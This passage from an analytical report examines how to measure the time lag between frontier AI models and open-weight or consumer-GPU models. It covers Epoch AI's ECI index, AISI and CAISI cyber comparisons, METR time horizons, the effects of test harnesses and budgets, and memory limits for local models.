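Epoch AI acknowledges that a logistic regression suits percentage scores better, but says it used straight lines because they are easier to interpret and the results were highly similar. The average lags are indeed similar on the published GPQA scores. Straight lines fitted to the record scores give 7.6 months, and straight lines fitted to their log-odds give 7.9. The estimates for the end of the period differ more, at 5.3 months using the scores and 6.4 using the log-odds. The second is closer to the 7.3 months between o1 and EXAONE 4.0. Estimates of the current lag, or of whether it is growing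 or shrinking, should therefore account for the 100% ceiling on scores, even though the averages are similar.

This can't explain the Arena result, since Arena ratings have no maximum.

### Changing hardware and extrapolation

The set of models that count as local can also change partway through the data, as it did when the RTX 5090 raised Epoch AI's size limit. QwQ-32B-Preview, with 33 billion parameters, scored 56% on GPQA Diamond in November 2024, before the newer card went on sale. The best model in the data that met the older limit had scored 38%. At the frontier's pace, gaining those 18 points would take almost eight months. The choice of limit mattered for only two weeks in this case, because Phi-4 then scored 57.5% with 15 billion parameters.

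A graphics card with more memory can give local scores a one-time boost, and a straight-line fit spreads that boost over the whole period, as if the models had improved faster. Projecting the line forward then assumes that consumer cards will keep gaining memory at a similar rate.

Projections also fail because local models can't be ahead of a frontier that includes them. A lag of 5.7 months that shrinks by 0.56 months per month reaches zero in about ten months, which would have been mid-2026, and then turns negative. The slopes have to converge before that happens, but the fit doesn't show when.

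### Local models in 2026

Epoch AI's list of open-model research includes newer estimates for open-weight models of any size, but no new version of the consumer-card study. No one seems to have published a comparable pair of fitted lines for local models in 2026.

A rough substitute is to fit only the frontier line and find when it reached each local model's score. Epoch AI publishes weekly values of its ECI trend for reasoning models. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, has an ECI of 142.4, which that trend reached in January 2025, a little over 14 months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released the same month, scores 145.0 and is 12.5 months behind. Both models are within the 40-billion-parameter limit.

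The lag estimates are quite uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the two scores correspond to lags of about 13 to 17 months for Gemma and 10 to 15 for Qwen, and these don't include any uncertainty in the frontier line. The data may also be missing a better local model.

Both lags are longer than the 2025 estimate of 6 to 12 months, but this does not show that local models have fallen further behind. The ECI is a different measure from the four used in the earlier study, and Epoch AI has no ECI score for either of the models that set the newest records in that study, EXAONE 4.0 32B and Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507.

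In July 2026, the blog solresol gave a longer estimate of 14 to 28 months from the frontier to consumer graphics cards, with 16 as the optimistic case. The estimate is a judgement rather than the result of a regression, and the blogger admits to a terrible forecasting record. The range is the sum of 4 to 8 months for open-weight models to catch up and 10 to 20 months for that ability to reach a consumer card. The extremes are less likely than the range suggests, because they require both steps to be fast or both to be slow.

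## Comparing models on a combined index

A combined index estimates one ability score for each model from whatever test results are available for it, so models don't have to be matched one test at a time. Since October 2025, most of Epoch AI's lag estimates have used its own index, the ECI, which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### From an incomplete table to one scale

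The method comes from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, for how quickly scores on it rise with ability. The equation that connects them is

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

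The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose four models have taken one or both of two tests:

| Model | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 5% |
| Q | 88% | 50% |
| R | 73% | not taken |
| S | not taken | 18% |

We set P's ability at 130 and Q's at 150. Rearranging the equation gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = α × (C − D), so the log-odds of a score rise linearly with ability. On the easier test, the log-odds are 0 for P and 2.0 for Q, so the slope is 2.0 / 20 = 0.10 and the difficulty is 130. On the harder test, the log-odds are −2.9 for P and 0 for Q, so the slope is about 0.15 and the difficulty is 150.

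We can now estimate the abilities of the other two models. R's score of 73% has log-odds of 1.0, so its estimated ability is 130 + 1.0/0.10 = 140. S's score of 18% has log-odds of −1.5, so its estimated ability is 150 − 1.5/0.15 = 140. The estimates are equal even though R and S have no test in common and their percentages are far apart. We can compare them only because P and Q were run on both tests.

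In practice, nobody knows the abilities in advance, and real scores never fit the equation exactly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, therefore estimates the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores.

The scale is arbitrary, since adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A different choice would change the gap in points but not the lag in months, because it wouldn't change the order in which models passed each other.

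*A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a benchmark is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. On the easier test above, one extra point of ability adds about 2.5 percentage points to a score of 50%, but less than half a percentage point to a score of 95%. A two-point error in the test score therefore shifts the estimated ability by 0.8 points at a score of 50% and by 4.2 points at 95%. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, those errors equal 0.7 and 3.6 months of progress.

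The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A local model built for coding could be closer to the frontier at coding than its ECI suggests. A model's ECI can also be too high if its only scores come from public tests that its developer tuned it on.

### Counting the lag day by day

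Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson produced Epoch AI's estimate of four months for open-weight models of any size. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they

1. took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far,
2. found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than it, and
3. counted the days since that date.

The published lag is the average of these 148 daily figures.

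A bootstrap determined whether one model was significantly better than another. It refitted the ECI to many random samples of the benchmark scores and compared the open-weight model with each earlier frontier model within the same sample. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

This 5% rule gives a lag of four months. The strict rule gives six months because it requires the open-weight model's main ECI estimate to be higher than the frontier model's.

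The table uses the scores that Epoch AI published with the estimate to show how the daily count behaves. It applies the strict rule to each model that held the open-weight record during those months, counting from the release of the first frontier model with a higher ECI.

| Best open-weight model | Held the record in 2026 | ECI | First frontier model above it | Lag on the first day, in months | Lag on the last day, in months |
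|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 to 26 January | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January to 6 April | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 to 19 April | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April to 28 May | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

These lags average 7.0 months over the 148 days, a month more than the published figure. Details of the calculation or later revisions to the scores may explain the difference, so a one-month change between two such estimates doesn't mean much.

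Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind when it came out and 8.0 months behind ten weeks later, because the calendar moved on and no better open-weight model appeared. A daily average includes this waiting time. If each new record-holder arrives L months behind the frontier and the next one follows T months later, the average is

average lag = L + T/2.

With L at five months and T at three, the daily average is 6.5 months. An ability is five months old when it first becomes available to download, and the best downloadable model is on average 6.5 months behind. If better local models come out less often than better open-weight models in general, the wait between releases will add more to the daily average for local models.

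Like the single-model rule, the strict rule is sensitive to tiny differences in score. GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5, which left it 8.0 months behind on its release day. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, GLM-5.1 had risen to 150.9, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was now the first frontier model ahead of it, so its lag on release day fell to 4.6 months.

### When uncertainty looks like catching up

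The 5% rule keeps a difference of 0.06 points from counting as meaningful, but it favours models with uncertain scores. In the September data, GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so a model counts as level with it under the rule if the top of the model's 90% interval is at least 150. MiniMax-M3 passes with a score of 147.8 because its interval reaches 150.5, while Kimi K2.5 fails despite its higher score of 148.2 because its interval ends at 149.4.

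This matters for local models because they usually have fewer test results. Epoch AI says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritises evaluations of frontier models and that its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". The interval for the local model Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B extends 3.0 points above its score, compared with 1.6 points for the much larger Kimi K2.6. Against a frontier model with a fixed score, the 5% rule would therefore count Qwen as caught up when it was still 2.6 months of frontier progress behind, and Kimi when it was 1.3 months behind.

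Only the part of the interval above a model's score can shorten its measured lag. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has an interval almost 12 points wide, but it extends only 2.6 points above the score. More testing would usually narrow these intervals, which could increase the measured lag even though the model hadn't gotten worse.

A missing score for an open-weight model has the opposite effect and can make the gap look too large. When Epoch AI first published a lag based on the ECI, in October 2025, the best open-weight model with a score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, 10.4 points behind GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked too large because it lacked enough results for newer open-weight models. It has since added a score for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out in September 2025. With the newer scores, the gap at the end of October 2025 was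 5.3 points.

To keep uncertain scores from shortening the lag, an analyst could apply the strict rule within every bootstrap sample and report the median lag with its range. A poorly tested local model would then get a wide range instead of a short lag. Local models with too few results to get an ECI would still need more testing.

### Converting points into months

Dividing the vertical gap by the frontier's pace checks these lags. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points for January to May 2026 is equivalent to 6.9 months if the frontier gains 14 points a year, or 6.4 months if it gains 15. The 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6.0 to 9.4 months at the slower pace. That whole range exceeds the four months from the 5% rule, and its lower end matches the six months from the strict rule.

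If open-weight models were both 8 points and four months behind, the frontier must have been gaining 24 points a year, far more than any of Epoch AI's estimates. With a six-month lag, it would have been gaining 16 points a year, which is close to the measured pace. So six months better describes how long the frontier had been ahead, and four months is the lag after allowing for noise in the scores.

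The October 2025 estimate has the same mismatch. Epoch AI gave a headline lag of three months for the period since January 2023, based on a calculated average of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). The average gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). A gain of 7 points in 3.5 months would again be 24 points a year.

That study also ignored differences that weren't statistically significant, so it counted DeepSeek-V2 (ECI 125) as having caught up with GPT-4 (ECI 126) after about 14 months. But it averaged the lag across ECI scores instead of days, which amounts to measuring threshold crossing at every point on the scale. The two averages agree if the frontier improves steadily. When it improves in jumps, a daily average gives more weight to long periods with little improvement, while an average across scores gives more weight to large jumps.

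In its 2026 study, Epoch AI described the gap as slightly larger than the one it found in October. But the new estimate of four months is well within the earlier interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI had also changed the period and the averaging. The two results are therefore weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind.

The pace used to convert points into months also has to match the period the lag covers. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for non-reasoning models, a gap of 7 points equals 14 months instead of 6. If a lag reaches back before September 2024, an analyst would have to convert the points gained before and after that date separately.

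### Chinese models

Epoch AI has also used the ECI to compare Chinese models with American ones, and found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The method is similar to the daily count above, but it treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point of each other, however uncertain the scores are. At 14 points a year, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

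Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Epoch AI says the gap for Chinese models closely resembles the one between open and closed models. Yet seven months is twice the 3.5 months it found for open-weight models over nearly the same period. The narrower allowance for ties probably explains part of the difference. The two groups also differ, because Meta's Llama models count as open-weight but not as Chinese. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B closed the open-weight gap, while the best Chinese models were still behind.

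### Cyber capabilities

An index can also cover a single field. In Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the benchmarks keep their difficulties and slopes from the general index, and each model gets a new ability estimate based only on its scores in that field. The cyber version also adds security benchmarks that aren't part of the general ECI. For an earlier cyber version, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack.

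In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry reported for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this index, scored as high as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. This overlaps with the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for the previous version, GLM-5.2, by matching it directly with closed models. AISI had found a longer lag of 6 to 10 months in earlier internal evaluations.

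These lags depend heavily on when the frontier last jumped. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on the earlier version of Epoch AI's cyber index. Until an open-weight model scores above the range that Mythos skipped, the closest frontier model will be one from before April, and the lag will grow by a month every month.

### CAISI's task-by-task method

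The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also uses item response theory, but it fits individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the chance that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. There is no slope, so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every task. CAISI rescales the results so that 400 points equal a tenfold increase in the odds. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points better should solve it about 91% of the time.

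The overall index uses 15 benchmarks and 35 models. Because each task has its own difficulty, CAISI can estimate a missing result from part of a test, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of hacking challenges. For the same reason, easy tasks have little influence on comparisons between strong models. GLM-5.2 and four other leading models all scored between 95% and 100% on the three mathematics tests, so those tests barely separate them. Their scores ranged from 42% to 80% on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages.

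CAISI names the closest American match but doesn't give a lag in months. It found GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and similar in cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Those two models came out 6.1 and 4.3 months earlier, respectively.

The developer's own comparison implies a much shorter lag. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would put it three weeks to two months behind. But CAISI found on its private software test that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which means a lag of more than 4.3 months.

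GLM-5.2's lag on the ECI is close to CAISI's estimate. The model scores 152.0 in Epoch AI's September data, and the first frontier model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released 6.9 months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, because it scored level with GPT-5.4. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 is 4.5 points ahead of GLM-5.2, or nearly four months of frontier progress. All three figures use the same release date for GLM-5.2, so the choice of index alone can double the measured lag.

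## Choosing the frontier model, date and test settings

After choosing a test and a rule for comparing scores, an analyst has to decide which models make up the frontier, which date to use for each one, and how much time, memory and help each model gets during the test. Any of these decisions can change the measured lag by months.

### Which models count as the frontier

The broadest definition of the frontier is the best score of any model, even one that only its developer can use. The lag behind that score measures how long an ability takes to get from the company that first had it to a home computer.

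A narrower reference is the best score of any model the public can use. The lag behind that score shows how long someone with only a gaming card waits for performance that others can already pay for. CAISI uses publicly released models to compare the United States with China. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 found a widening gap.

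An analyst can also measure the lag behind one developer's series, such as Anthropic's Claude models. This suits someone deciding whether to drop a Claude subscription, but the result depends on how Claude compares with rival models as well as on how fast local models improve.

The reference could also be the paid model that most subscribers use. This is probably closest to what people have in mind when they ask whether a local model can replace their subscription, but identifying it takes usage data as well as test scores.

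Adding models to the reference group can lengthen the lag but can't shorten it, because the first model to reach a given score in the larger group can't have come out later than the first in the smaller group. The table applies four references to DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out on 1 December 2025 and has an ECI of 146.5 in Epoch AI's data from May 2026. The model is far too large to run on a gaming graphics card, but the lag is calculated the same way for a local model.

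| Reference | First model with a higher ECI | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, dated by announcement | o3 | 20 December 2024 | 11.4 |
| Any publicly usable model | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 7.5 |
| Anthropic's models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models | None by then | n/a | No lag |

The last row represents a typical paid model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 143.1, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was already ahead of it. The 2.1-month lag behind Anthropic's models is short mainly because Anthropic reached this level five and a half months after OpenAI.

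Results can vary just as much with the choice of a single rival. scaling01 counted the results that Moonshot published for its open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. If winning most of the benchmarks counts as catching up, Kimi K3 had caught up with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol but not with Fable 5.

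### Announcement and release dates

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Any lag measured from o3 therefore changes by 3.8 months depending on which date the analyst uses.

The announcement date is better for estimating when the ability first existed, and the release date for estimating when people could use it. But a developer can change a model between those dates. The ECI of o3 comes from tests of the released version, so pairing that score with the December announcement date assumes that the model was already as good then.

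Later versions of a model cause a similar problem. Epoch AI's data gives the November 2024 version of GPT-4o both its own release date and that of the original, 13 May 2024. Using the May date would put the later version's score on the frontier more than six months early and could lengthen the measured lag by as much. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates models by their first release, even where AISI tested a later version, and warns that this may understate the pace of improvement.

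The lag for a local model should end when people can download its parameters, since nobody can run it at home before then. For example, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but promised to release the parameters at the end of that month.

A lag may be counted back from the date of a report rather than from either model's release. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, published *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* on 5 March 2025. The report put open-weight models level with the best models of seven months earlier. On 76 tasks testing general autonomy, DeepSeek's R1 did slightly better than o1-preview, which came out 4.3 months before R1 and 5.7 months before the report. On a separate set of AI research tasks, R1 was only comparable to GPT-4o, from May 2024. The seven months is probably a rough judgement across both sets, counted back from the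 date of the report.

### Models the public can't use

Epoch AI warns that it may underestimate the lag for open-weight models because leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. Suppose a withheld model reaches 80 points in April, a public model reaches 80 in September, and a local model reaches 80 the following June. The local model trails the withheld model by 14 months but the public one by 9.

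Leaving out a withheld model changes the lag only at scores that model reached first. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. AISI matched the open-weight GLM-5.2 to models from February 2026 and earlier, so including Mythos Preview would not change GLM-5.2's lag. It would immediately increase the gap in points, and it could lengthen the lag of a later open model that reached Mythos Preview's level.

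Even then, leaving out Mythos Preview might have little effect. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began. GPT-5.5 was available through OpenAI's API the same month. At any score both models reached, the starting date would move by only a few weeks.

The main argument against counting unreleased models is that they have few published scores, and those are hard to check. Independent testers sometimes get early access. AISI, for example, has tested some models before release. But AISI notes that these versions may have different safeguards from the public ones, and other researchers can't repeat the tests.

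METR's chart of how long a task AI models can complete includes an early version of Mythos Preview. When METR added this entry, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, according to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. So even an independent test may not give a precise enough score to measure a lag from.

Counting unreleased models only on the frontier side would also bias the comparison, since open-weight developers have unreleased models too. Kimi K3 was one of them until its parameters came out.

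AISI is mainly interested in the lag as time for cyber defenders with access to the most capable closed models to prepare. For that purpose, the lag should be measured from when defenders get access, even if public release comes later. For someone comparing models run on a home computer with those available by subscription, it should be measured from public release.

One model can need different starting dates for different abilities. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to make it available to paying ChatGPT users within days. Such a short delay hardly matters for a lag in general ability measured in months. But the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so Astra's full cyber score can't serve as a reference for what the public could use.

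### Reasoning effort and harness

Evaluators run a model inside a harness, the software that gives it the task, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra's best scores on the same day were 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The table gives the scores and costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at each level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts.

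| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

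The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves their hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

With the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on effort, though more effort didn't always help. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. With the Provider Adapter, effort made little difference, but scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference. A $20,000 spending limit would have excluded every Standard run but allowed four of the Provider Adapter runs.

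In July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old text raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. Bigio and Sanders recommended using these settings in evaluations because they match how people use the models in OpenAI's products.

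OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the diagnosis. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Either harness can give a fair measure of the lag if local and frontier models get equivalent treatment.

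Mixing the two can give a badly wrong lag. Suppose a local model scores 30% on the public games in a harness its developer built to preserve its reasoning. Next to GPT-5.6 Sol's official 13.3%, the local model looks more than a generation too advanced, and the analyst would look for a match among later frontier models. But Sol scored 38.3% with similar memory features, which puts the local model behind Sol and makes the lag at least as long as the time since Sol's release.

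Press coverage of Astra made this mistake. The widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% compared Sol in the Standard harness with Astra in the Provider Adapter, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The Next Web had used the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

On software tasks, a better harness can also improve results more than a new generation of models does. AISI used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, to compare frontier models in a basic harness with the best agents that outside developers had built around such models. In late 2024, the better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest models in a basic harness didn't match the previous generation's best agent, though the gap appeared to be narrowing in AISI's latest tests.

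A combined index can hide these differences. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 the same ECI, 153.7, with no reasoning and with extra-high effort. A user therefore can't tell from a matching ECI which setting of GPT-5.2 a local model can replace.

### Attempts and budgets

A model that fails once may succeed on another try. If it solves a task with probability p and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

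1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The forum post *louismegatron's shortform* applied this formula to METR's older data and estimated that Chinese open-weight models could get results similar to those of American frontier models by attempting each task twice, and would still cost less. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. This is easy if the task has an automatic test but harder if a person has to check the work.

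The formula has to be applied task by task. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solves that last third half the time, its average success rate is 50%. Putting 50% into the formula gives 75% for two attempts, but the correct figure is about 58%, because a second attempt helps only with the last third.

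Analysts also have to decide whether equal budgets mean equal tokens or equal money. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run would cover about 71 DeepSeek runs. The budget for a local model would be different again, since its owner pays mostly for the graphics card and then waits for the answer.

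### AISI's side-by-side test

In its July 2026 study, AISI gave open and closed models the same limits on short tasks that each test a narrow cyber skill and on long tests in simulated networks. It used 70 of its 96 short tasks to allow comparison with older results, and gave each model five attempts per task with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Among the long tests, it published detailed results for The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs at this test, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

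| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months does not cover the last result, because DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier. The range holds for GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but for DeepSeek only on the short tasks.

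The 6-to-10-month lag AISI measured earlier was for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Reusing the same 70 tasks makes the comparison more reliable, but AISI didn't publish the individual 2025 results, so outsiders can't check how much of the change depends on particular models.

GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four difficulty levels, though only eight of the 70 tasks were at the hardest level. The closed models closest to it stayed the same when AISI ran the full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the original limit.

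The budget could matter more on The Last Ones. If the test had stopped about a third of the way through, where GLM-5.2 fell behind Claude Opus 4.6, the measured lag would have been about four months instead of nearly seven. AISI can't tell from these runs whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

AISI has only a few long tests and didn't tune its set-up for open models, though its other long tests gave broadly similar results. Refusals had little effect on the results because DeepSeek refused only a few short tasks, which AISI retried. The results don't measure lags outside cyber, and AISI doesn't assume that open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

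### METR's open-weight results

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

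The lags on METR's tasks have mostly been longer than R1's 4.3 months. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur's *METR* page, METR found DeepSeek-V3 roughly level with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out six months earlier. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?* gives Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, a time horizon of 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a lag of 8.4 months.

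AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar difference between agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself, and ordinary benchmarks. Using models released up to October 2025, it estimated a lag of four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and at most eight months on METR's tasks. AISI suggests that developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily to popular benchmarks, or that open models may have more trouble with long tasks. The second explanation would matter a great deal to anyone who wants a local model to work unattended.

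METR's set-ups also varied. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most models in METR's earlier data used the same harness, but METR modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. For its current measurements, METR chooses a suitable harness for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, then runs each task six times. Choosing a harness for each model should bring out more of its ability, but the horizon then describes the model and harness together.

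The open models may also have been tested with less help from their developers. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists most of its closed-model evaluations as partnerships with the developers, while its three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models had no company involvement. Developers who work with an evaluator can point out bad settings. METR doesn't report how much developer involvement changed the results, but the difference could have lengthened the measured lag.

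Kimi K2 Thinking is the last open-weight model in METR's update log, which runs to May 2026. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the old set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and introduced new testing software. According to louismegatron, the new dataset has no Chinese models. The old open-weight results aren't directly comparable with frontier results on the new tasks, so METR's data supports an estimate of the lag for late 2025 but not a current one. METR also warns that its chart shouldn't be treated as a complete record of the most capable models.

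### Agentic scores for local models

The open-weight models in AISI's 2026 study are far too large to run on a gaming card, as are the Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3 and R1 models that METR tested. The available agentic scores for small models often come from the developer, which picks the harness, the token limit and the number of attempts. Comparing such a score with a frontier model's independent result could understate the lag by several months.

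Conditions at home may be very different from those in the developer's test. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis describes using Qwen 3.6 27B at his small software company. He cites scores of 77.2% for Qwen and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. But in his work, Qwen sometimes repeated itself for half an hour or corrupted a file while trying to fix it, and he wouldn't leave it unattended on a long task.

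This is one user's experience, and his settings may have contributed. He limits the model's reasoning to 2,048 tokens, while one of Epoch AI's entries for Claude Opus 4.6 allows 120,000. He also noticed more looping around the time he turned reasoning back on. But he used a professional card with 96 GB of memory, so a VRAM shortage is an unlikely cause.

Long tests can also take weeks on a home computer. Ellis got about 40 to 50 tokens a second from a Qwen model on an older gaming card. If a model had to generate a tenth of AISI's 2.5-million-token limit at 45 tokens a second, one attempt would take about an hour and a half. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks would take more than three weeks, not counting the time the model needs to process its input. An evaluator could rent several identical cards or apply the same lower token limit to every model.

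A fair test would run the local model and several older frontier models in the same harness with the same limits. The older models matter most, because the local model's score is likely to match one of theirs. Their original scores often come from older harnesses, and a better harness might raise them. If the local model then matched an even earlier frontier model, the measured lag would grow even though the local model's score stayed the same.

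## Calculating what fits on one or two consumer cards

A memory calculation determines which models count as local. Epoch AI's limits of 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090 depend on assumptions about file size, text length and the card. Changing one assumption can admit or exclude the model that sets the local record, which can change the measured lag by months.

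### Epoch AI's formula

Epoch AI divides the memory a model needs into three parts:

VRAM = weights + KV cache + overhead

Epoch allows an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for the weights of a 4-bit model, slightly more than half a byte because quantized files also contain scaling factors. It allows 6.6 GiB for an 8,000-token KV cache, which stores data about the text the model has already processed. The last 2 GiB are for the software itself.

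A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a decimal gigabyte (GB). Epoch counts a 24 GB card as 24 billion bytes, or 22.4 GiB. Subtracting the cache and the overhead leaves 13.8 GiB, or 14.8 billion bytes, for the weights. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, that is enough for about 27 billion parameters. A 32 GB card has 29.8 GiB, which leaves 21.2 GiB for the weights, enough for 42 billion parameters. Epoch gives this limit as about 40 billion.

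The formula counts all of a model's parameters, which puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage. Epoch notes that these models perform better than ordinary (dense) models with the same number of active parameters, but worse than dense models with the same total number.

Many 4-bit files are larger than Epoch assumes because they keep some parts of the model at higher precision. *I tried to organize the state of local LLMs* (Mori Shige, 2026) lists Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B at 23 GB, which is 0.66 bytes per parameter. *Qwen3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development* (Migdał, 2026) lists Qwen 3.6 27B at a little under 18 GB, and Playtech's *O placă video NVIDIA veche de șase ani poate fi mai bună* lists it at about 19 GB, or roughly 0.7 bytes per parameter. If Epoch assumed 0.66 bytes per parameter and changed nothing else, its limits would fall to about 22 and 34 billion parameters.

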